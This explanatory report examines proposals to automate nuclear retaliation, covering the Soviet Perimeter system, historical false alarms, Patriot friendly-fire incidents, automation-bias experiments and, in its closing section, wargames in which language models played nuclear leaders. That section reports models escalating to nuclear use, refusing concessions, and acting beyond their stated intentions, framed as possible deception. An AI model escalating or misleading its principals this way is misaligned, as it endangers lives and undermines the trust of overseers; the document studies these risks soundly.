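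Lowther and McGiffin also argue that automatic launch would make the threat of retaliation more credible. Retaliation after a devastating attack would kill millions of people and save few or none, so an attacker might bet that a surviving leader would not order it, whereas software would launch anyway. They suggest that in a crisis the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary.

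An aggressor could also automate its nuclear threats. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) presents a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Respondents in the paper's survey experiment in Britain found such threats more credible when they were automated. In practice, however, outsiders could not verify that a system was automated, just as they cannot verify a promise of human control. A state could therefore gain some of the benefit by bluffing, or it could build a real system and not be believed.

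The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described "eerie similarities" between the American proposal and the Soviet system. Lowther and McGiffin had written that their system would go further, because it would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack. Their later version adds a requirement that several algorithms of different designs agree at each step, with a person stepping in if they don't. This safeguard helps only if the algorithms make different mistakes. They might well make the same ones if they were all trained on the same recorded launches.

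A rough calculation shows how safe an automatic launch system would have to be. If the chance of a decapitating attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and automation would halve it, automation lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000 per year. Assuming a mistaken launch is as bad as the attack, automation reduces the expected harm only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below 1 in 2,000 per year. To show this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone, engineers would need about 6,000 years without a failure. They could run simulations instead, but those include only the failures that someone has thought of.

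The record of human control doesn't prove much by this standard either. The United States has kept missiles on alert for about 60 years without a mistaken launch, which shows only that the yearly chance of one is probably below 5%. The argument for human control therefore rests more on people's ability to notice what designers failed to foresee than on their record.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

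The nearest thing to a real automatic launch system is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Podvig reconstructs the wider Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and some documents:

1. In peacetime, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. After a validated alarm, a duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, set up a conference call. It probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
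3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. This did not launch anything. It opened the channels for a launch order and gave a reserve command post conditional authority to issue one.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could then order a launch or decline to.
5. If there had been explosions and both the leaders and the main command post were lost, the reserve post could give the order.
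6. Perimeter's command missiles could carry the order, broadcasting it directly to missiles in their silos and bypassing every level of command in between.

The Soviets tested the last part on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station signalled to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which took off and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first took them for an ordinary test.

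The accounts largely agree about the rockets, the sensors and the need for leaders to activate the system in a crisis, but they disagree about the number and role of the people in the bunker. Blair, who interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, describes a small team that carried out mechanical steps while everything else was automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in *Wired*, describes one man with a launch button and the authority to retaliate. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* mentions three duty officers.

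Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the Soviet military deployed an automatic trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed one, for use only in a crisis.

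A document from the time supports Danilevich. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) published his memo, in which he also suggested notifying the adversary about the system. Belyakov was in a good position to know what existed, and he was not recalling it years later. The memo does not cover later developments, however. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats a former Soviet colonel's account that Perimeter itself entered service only in 1985.

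Podvig concludes that Perimeter's fully automatic mode never operated and that someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation, but he says nobody knows how much freedom the operators had. That freedom matters because an officer ordered to press a button when three lights come on is in the loop but contributes almost no judgement. Perimeter was probably a form of pre-delegation with automatic sensors and transmission, so Blair's account of a mostly automated system and Podvig's account of a human decision may differ little.

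Perimeter seems to have outlived the Soviet Union. In 2009 ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quoted Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the *Wired* article, as saying the system was still in place but on lower alert. Lowther and McGiffin cite a former commander of Russia's missile forces who said Perimeter worked and had been improved. Neither account shows how much its operators now decide.

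### Other ways to guarantee retaliation

Automation is one of several ways to make sure that an attacker cannot escape retaliation:

| Method | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch | Leaders in advance, then software | A false alarm may meet no human check |
| Pre-delegation | A lower commander | More people are able to start a nuclear war |
| Sealed orders on submarines | A leader in advance, then the crew | The crew may misjudge what has happened |
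| Survivable submarines | The leader or a successor, later | Better tracking could expose them |
| Waiting out the attack | The leader or a successor, later | Some weapons and perhaps the leaders are lost |

Pre-delegation was the American counterpart to Perimeter. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, US commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like Perimeter's. This authority was broader than the NORAD commander's permission to use defensive weapons. It also let more people make the decision, any of whom could be mistaken.

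O'Brien mentions Britain's letter of last resort, in which the prime minister gives submarine commanders sealed instructions to open if the government has been destroyed. As with the choices that Lowther and McGiffin want a president to store, a leader decides in advance, but people on the submarine must first satisfy themselves that their government is gone. O'Brien also suggests using mobile command posts and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, which would give an airborne president extra hours to decide.

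The simplest answer is to wait out the attack, which the Soviet Union chose to do for a time. In the late 1960s a commission considered launching on warning but recommended absorbing a strike before retaliating. This did not require most Soviet weapons to survive. The assumption in one Soviet document cited by Podvig was that only about 15% of mobile launchers would be left, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviets began preparing to launch during an attack, but only after the first explosions.

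James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, recommended a delayed response for the United States too, in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). Lowther and McGiffin accept that a stronger ability to retaliate after an attack could deter one, and suggest moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. But they object that relying on retaliation would mean radically changing current plans, accepting many American deaths in the first strike and perhaps losing the country's leaders. The objection about deaths is weak, because launching early would not stop missiles already in flight. The possible loss of the leaders is a more serious objection, but successors and mobile command posts reduce that risk without automation.

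The same article lists two other options. One is to attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to strike. The other is to station missiles close to adversaries so that they face the same time pressure and agree to negotiate. Both would make a mistaken war more likely. Attacking first would require leaders to act on evidence even less certain than a missile warning, and missiles near Russia or China would give those governments a stronger reason to automate.

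### Which states have most reason to automate

Secure retaliatory forces make automation less useful because a country that has them can wait and still retaliate. Suppose a country needs 50 surviving warheads to deter an attack. Country A has 600, half of them on submarines at sea, so it keeps 300 even if it waits and loses everything on land. Country B has 60 warheads at fixed sites and expects 5% to survive, which leaves three. Country A can wait for hours while its leaders, or their successors, work out what happened. Country B has to launch before the missiles land, so it gains far more from a machine that decides in seconds.

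McGuire gives another reason why Russia built a dead hand and the United States did not. He thinks Moscow trusts its officers less to carry out a launch order, whereas Washington has trained crews and backup plans, though this is an American official's view of a rival. Podvig's history also suggests a more practical reason. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would have had very little time to act on a warning.

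The promises of human control will therefore probably last longest in the United States, Britain and France, which can retaliate from submarines. Russia also has submarines, as well as mobile missiles, but it already has Perimeter, and changing the instructions given to Perimeter's operators would be much easier than building such a system from nothing. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use after Russia receives reliable data about a missile launch. Podvig thinks this statement may be partly meant to keep attackers guessing, and that the basic procedures probably haven't changed.

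China has roughly 600 warheads, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite a projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Its leaders will have more reason to automate launch if they rely on silos and a quick launch than if they put many of the new warheads on submarines and mobile launchers. North Korea, with its small arsenal and isolated leadership, probably has the strongest incentive to automate. It is also one of the two nuclear states missing from the list of public commitments.

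These rankings depend on submarines staying hidden. McGuire doubts anyone can count on this even for the next five to ten years, because AI is good at picking weak signals out of noise. Vaddi doesn't think submarines will become easy to find soon, but he says even a 10% increase in the risk to them might change how the United States deploys its forces. Shanahan warns that reliable tracking would give states more reason to strike first. If an enemy could destroy 90% of Country A's submarine warheads as well as everything on land, only 30 warheads would survive, and Country A would face the same pressure as Country B.

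Even then, automation would not be the obvious first response. A navy could build more submarines or use decoys, and an army could disperse missiles on land. Today's missile submarines also have crews, unlike missile silos, so a country that relies on them to wait safely before launching keeps people aboard part of its nuclear force, even though none of the public promises requires it to.

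## False alarms and failures of automated weapons

One argument for keeping people in the launch decision is that they notice what designers failed to foresee. There are examples of this in the history of false alarms, but fewer than popular accounts suggest. In several American cases, officers rejected an alarm mainly by comparing one screen with another, which software could also have done.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the formal conferences that American command posts held between January 1979 and June 1980. There were 3,703 routine conferences about harmless sources of heat or changes to the sensors, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four went up to the next level, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, and none reached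 the third level, which brings in the president.

Some false alarms result from a deliberate design choice. A satellite sensitive enough to detect every missile launch will also detect many other things in the atmosphere and on the ground that give off heat much like a missile's exhaust.

### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, five days after it began operating, the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, misidentified echoes from the moon as a possible missile threat, but it predicted no impact points. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering so that the moon could not cause another alarm. The basic facts come from a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and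 Warning, 1945-1972*, which doesn't give the alarm's duration.

In 1957 the Air Force asked for radars that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, according to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Nobody seems to have considered echoes from the moon. The technical account *BMEWS* explains that the beam was strong enough to reach the moon and return about two seconds later.

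Later accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the radar indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles and NORAD's maximum alert. An old press cutting, *4-Minute Nightmare*, mentions one missile. The declassified study is the better source, and near-certainty of a massive attack is hard to reconcile with a radar that predicted no impacts.

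The same cutting describes another false signal, more than a year later, that sent American bombers to their runways for four minutes. It reassured readers that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before giving a final order to attack. That was true of bombers, which can take off on doubtful evidence and turn back, but not of missiles.

### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

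On 3 October 1979 a west coast radar indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started a higher-level call to Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered making that call but did not, whereas software would have followed the rule.

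Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at several command posts showed a huge Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got onto the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual explanation, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion.

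Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute because they also received some data directly from the sensors. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference declared the alarm false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

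NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is probably more accurate because he wrote it in a secret memo to the president within two weeks of the event, though he had a reason to sound reassuring.

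In March 1980, real missiles led to a threat conference. The Soviet Union had launched several from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the possible impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memo published by the National Security Archive, the conference ended after five minutes, when officers could tell that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

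A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of May and June 1980. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began turning some of the zeros into twos.

On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. A much longer alarm followed on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

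1. SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
2. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 missiles.
3. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and a little later 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.
4. After 32 minutes the Pentagon ended its threat conference, and a minute later SAC ended its alert.

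Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different data. Even so, the response kept growing. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

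On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which caused another alarm. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter that a program change made after 3 June should have identified the error immediately but hadn't.

At least one senior official believed a false warning for several minutes. Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff, describes the episode in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

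Gates's story mentions exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but Kimball dates the call to Brzezinski to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, given the hour of the call and that Odom monitored that night's conference. On either date, the sensors did not confirm the alarm, and Brzezinski knew it was false only because someone told him in time.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. But the Government Accountability Office later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." These judgements differ less than they appear to, because although the bombers were minutes from taking off, an attack would have required several more decisions after take-off.

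A program that compared NORAD's message with the sensor data would have rejected the June alarms faster than the officers did, but nobody had written one. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of attack, and SAC did not tell him to compare the two sources first until after the alarms. The people on duty made a check that the designers had not built in, which is some evidence for human control, even though the check was easy to automate.

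### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre for Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow, when the computer indicated with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had no second screen that could settle whether the attack was real, but he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars would have detected real missiles roughly a quarter of an hour after launch, and they detected none. The usual explanation is that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

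Petrov's decision is the clearest case of a person using knowledge that the machine lacked. He reasoned about what an enemy would plausibly do, which no sensor could detect. He also said that he had been far from certain, and that colleagues with a purely military education might have passed the warning on. A rule that puts a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that the person will question a false alarm as he did.

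Popular accounts also exaggerate Petrov's role. He could not launch anything, and even if his superiors had accepted the alarm, the procedure Podvig reconstructs would normally have made them wait for nuclear explosions before launching. Most of the evidence about that night comes from what Petrov and other officers said years later, so the details are less reliable than those in Brown's memos.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar correctly detected a launch, but to its operators the rocket resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who told reporters the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Tracking showed within minutes that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

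Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, a failure that better radar would not have fixed. It is uncertain how close Russian leaders came to considering retaliation, because much of the story rests on their own public statements, and Yeltsin may have wanted to show that the system worked.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

None of these alarms led to an attack, but supervised automation killed three airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot's computer classifies the objects on its radar and can either recommend a target to the crew or, in automatic mode, fire unless the crew stops it.

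In the first case, a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the stored description of one. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault in its equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

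The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such a missile were very broad. It also found that the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. There was a human in the loop, in that a person had to authorise the shot, but that person had little information besides the computer's classification. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking.

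On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that nobody meant the order to bring the launchers to readiness as an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, apparently successfully, so turning off the automation would have carried risks too. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

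### Gaps in the record

Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of false alarms from these cases. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of computer and communications faults that produced false data, although its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that there might be two or three a year. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis also remained almost unknown for many years, and Soviet and Russian records are even harder to get. According to the National Security Archive, Blair believes that American warning failures continued after 1980 without leading to alerts.

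The record also contains only outcomes that people survived. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to describe it. The fact that people caught every serious false alarm on record is therefore weaker evidence of human reliability than it seems.

People also caught most of these false alarms in fairly good conditions. The National Security Archive summarises an argument by Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan that the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Petrov's alarm, however, came at a tense time, less than a month after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

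People also caused or worsened several of the false alarms they later caught. Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. NORAD engineers set off the alarm of 6 June 1980, and someone in Russia failed to pass on the Norwegian notice. Errors like these are a reason to design and manage warning systems better, but not to take people out of the launch decision. If that decision were automated, the people who install, test and fund the computers could still make the same mistakes, and nobody would be there to catch the resulting false alarms.

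### How likely an alarm is to be real

The Patriot's problem is worse for nuclear warning, because real attacks are so much rarer. An illustrative calculation shows how much. None of these figures is an estimate. Suppose that:

- a real attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year
- the system always detects a real attack
- the system also produces a false alarm 0.5 times a year, or once every two years.

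Over 1,000 years there would be about one real alarm and 500 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5), or about 0.2%, even though the system never misses an attack.

If a human reviewer then rejects 99% of false alarms but also 5% of real ones, five false alarms and 0.95 real ones would pass over the same 1,000 years. An alarm that passes would be real about 16% of the time (0.95 / 5.95).

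| Arrangement | Real alarms passed per 1,000 years | False alarms passed per 1,000 years | Chance that a passed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| One reviewer | 0.95 | 5 | 16% |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Sensors with 100 times fewer false alarms, no reviewer | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| The same better sensors and one reviewer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

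A system that launched automatically on every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every two years. Adding the reviewer would reduce mistaken launches to one every 200 years. But the reviewer would also miss one real attack in 20, which on these assumptions means one missed attack every 20,000 years. Brown worried about this kind of error too, and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

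The reviewer is a big improvement, but five in six of the alarms it passes are still false, which is too many to justify a launch. In the earlier calculation, automatic retaliation reduced expected harm only if the chance of a mistaken launch was below 1 in 2,000 per year. With a false alarm every two years, that would require rejecting 99.9% of them, and this reviewer lets through ten times as many as that limit allows. Governments therefore need either further independent checks or a plan that lets them wait for nuclear explosions before responding.

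As with the two key-holders in the earlier example, the second reviewer helps this much only if the two reviewers make mistakes independently. NORAD's several command posts provide some independence, but in June 1980 one chip sent false data to more than one of them.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. Suppose that a two-week crisis carries a 1% chance of attack. At the same rate of false alarms, the chance of a false alarm during those two weeks would be 1.9%, so an alarm would be real about 34% of the time. An alarm that passed the reviewer would be real 98% of the time. This is a reason to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, as people do. But frightened reviewers may reject fewer false alarms. If they caught only 80%, an alarm that passed would be real about 71% of the time.

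If a president switched Lowther and McGiffin's system to automatic for such a crisis, with no further check, a mistaken launch during those two weeks would be nearly twice as likely as the attack the system was meant to deter.

### Whether better sensors or AI would solve the problem

Sensors have ended false alarms as well as caused them. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* argues that the most important strategic role of warning systems has been to reassure American and Russian leaders that they were not under attack. The record supports this view. In November 1979 and June 1980, working satellites and radars allowed officers to dismiss the false displays quickly.

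Engineers can also prevent particular failures from happening again. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable. NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million, and changed the format of its line-check messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings. AI could plausibly do more by continuously comparing all the sensor data and, when an attack was falsely reported, showing within seconds that no missiles had been launched. That would give a president more time to think, which is a good reason to use AI in warning systems.

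Fixing the faults behind past false alarms is a weak reason to let AI trigger a response. The causes have included the moon, a test program, a faulty computer chip, reflected sunlight and a scientific rocket, so fixing one did little to prevent the next. The GAO accepted that radars could again give false indications of launches, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions." Fixes can also fail, as NORAD's did within three days in June 1980.

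New equipment seems especially risky. Thule's radar was five days old, NORAD was still upgrading its computers in 1979, and Petrov's satellites had only recently entered service. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but replacing old warning software with AI would probably bring a new period of unfamiliar faults, even without an enemy feeding the system false signals.

Requiring two types of sensor to agree would have stopped many of these alarms without human judgement. It would have helped less in March 1980 or January 1995, when the missile or rocket was real and multiple sensors could have correctly detected it. A few more minutes of tracking resolved those alarms, but an automatic system would have to be programmed to wait that long.

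The table also shows how much a government would lose by replacing people with better sensors. If it cut false alarms by a factor of 100 and kept a reviewer, an alarm would be real 95% of the time. If it then removed the reviewer because the sensors had improved, the figure would fall to 17%, about the same as with the old sensors and a reviewer.

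## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated decisions

The calculation on false alarms assumed a reviewer who rejects 99% of them. A real officer might reject far fewer, especially one who tends to accept what the computer reports. Experiments can test how much people defer to machines, though only in tasks much simpler than judging a nuclear attack. Researchers have also had AI models play national leaders in simulated crises, and have asked British voters and politicians how they would respond to an automated nuclear threat.

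### How often people follow a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, a task much like the one the Patriot crews got wrong in 2003. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

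People began with five practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and they could change their answer. People were told the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right half the time, at random.

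People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This understates how often they followed advice that contradicted their first answer, because random advice on a question with two options agrees with that answer about half the time. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, people switched in roughly 45% of disagreements.

Participants deferred a lot to an adviser that was no better than a coin toss, but their own judgement was hardly better. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than by guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser that had supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment therefore shows that people take advice on a task they find hard, which is a weaker finding than that they trust machines too much.

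Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest combined scores had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The drop at the highest scores is based on fewer people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9.

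Respondents also deferred to human advisers. They followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but less often when it described the adviser as still in testing. A president who relied only on human staff would also risk accepting bad advice.

Horowitz and Kahn's results from the public can't show how large the effect would be among missile-warning officers. They argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for military personnel because fairly junior staff would do this kind of identification, and there is no reason to expect them to perform differently than the public. This is doubtful, because a trained operator should recognise far more than half of the aircraft, so would need less advice, and would have to answer for a mistake. Training can also make things worse, as it apparently did for the Patriot crew that had learned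 to trust its system. Horowitz and Kahn themselves suggest repeating the work with people in national security jobs.

### AI models as leaders in crisis games

Payne (2026) acknowledges in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes letting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make nuclear decisions. But the models could still influence those decisions. General Cotton wanted AI to help bring a president new options within minutes, and a model that leaned towards escalation might offer mostly aggressive ones.

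Researchers published early wargames with language models in 2024. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues found several models inclined to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and then had language models simulate the teams' responses. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

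Lamparth and colleagues also varied the descriptions of the simulated players, but describing them as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A planning staff would therefore have been unwise to use these models to predict how a particularly cautious or reckless enemy would behave.

Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate game with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games in pairs, each model leading one of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the early Cold War. A turn worked as follows:

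1. Each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which could be different.
3. It chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. It saw a description of each action but not its numerical value.
4. Both actions took effect at once. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap.
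5. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it up by one to three steps. The opponent saw the result but could not tell that it was an accident.

A side won outright by gaining a large enough lead in territory. The table shows how far the games escalated. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Level | Games | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
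|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and deployments | All (both sides in 95%) | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 95% | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 76% | 36% | 64% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | Three occurrences | 14%, both by accident | 0% | 7% |

Payne reports a figure of 95% for both nuclear strikes and signalling, which helps to explain some confusing press coverage. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first reported that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, but later gave 95% as the figure for signalling. The article also attributed Gemini's 79% rate of tactical use to GPT-5.2, and reported GPT-5.2's 14% rate of all-out war without mentioning the accidents.

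Even Payne's figure for tactical use may be slightly high. He counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two actions that only threaten cities. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these happened in three separate games and no strike followed, the models used nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games (81%) rather than in 20.

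All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides had been warned of an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents that escalated its chosen actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another. A human leader who made the same choices would have faced the same risk of accidents. If the chance of an accident is 10% per turn, a side that stays at the nuclear level for ten turns has about a 65% chance of at least one.

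None of the models made a concession, although the list of possible actions included eight, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating action they chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats and strikes rarely persuaded the other side to back down. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

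The rules probably explain much of this behaviour. A side that chose a less escalatory action than its opponent lost territory, and territory decided who won. Losing forces weakened a side in later turns, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. The scenarios also strongly discouraged the models from showing restraint. One included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and another stated that success required "decisive nuclear action".

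The rules can't explain everything, however, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

### Deadlines, bluffing and the missing human baseline

GPT-5.2 was much less restrained in scenarios with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons as one of the six sides it played without a deadline, and as all eight it played with one. If the deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Claude's behaviour changed much less between the two kinds of scenario.

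The deadline may not have been the cause, though, since Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one. The scenarios with deadlines also included the imminent attack and an enemy plot to overthrow the government, either of which could have made a model more aggressive. Still, an evaluator testing GPT-5.2 as an adviser only in the calmer scenarios could easily have approved it as cautious.

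The models made this mistake about one another. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike. It still predicted another threat, but GPT-5.2's action led to all-out war. People also fail to act on dangers they have noticed, so giving a leader a model's forecast as a second opinion would not necessarily correct the leader's errors.

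Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 60% of its most escalatory actions went beyond what it had announced. This is weak evidence that a model would deceive its own commanders, because the announcements were for the opponent and Payne had designed the game to allow bluffing.

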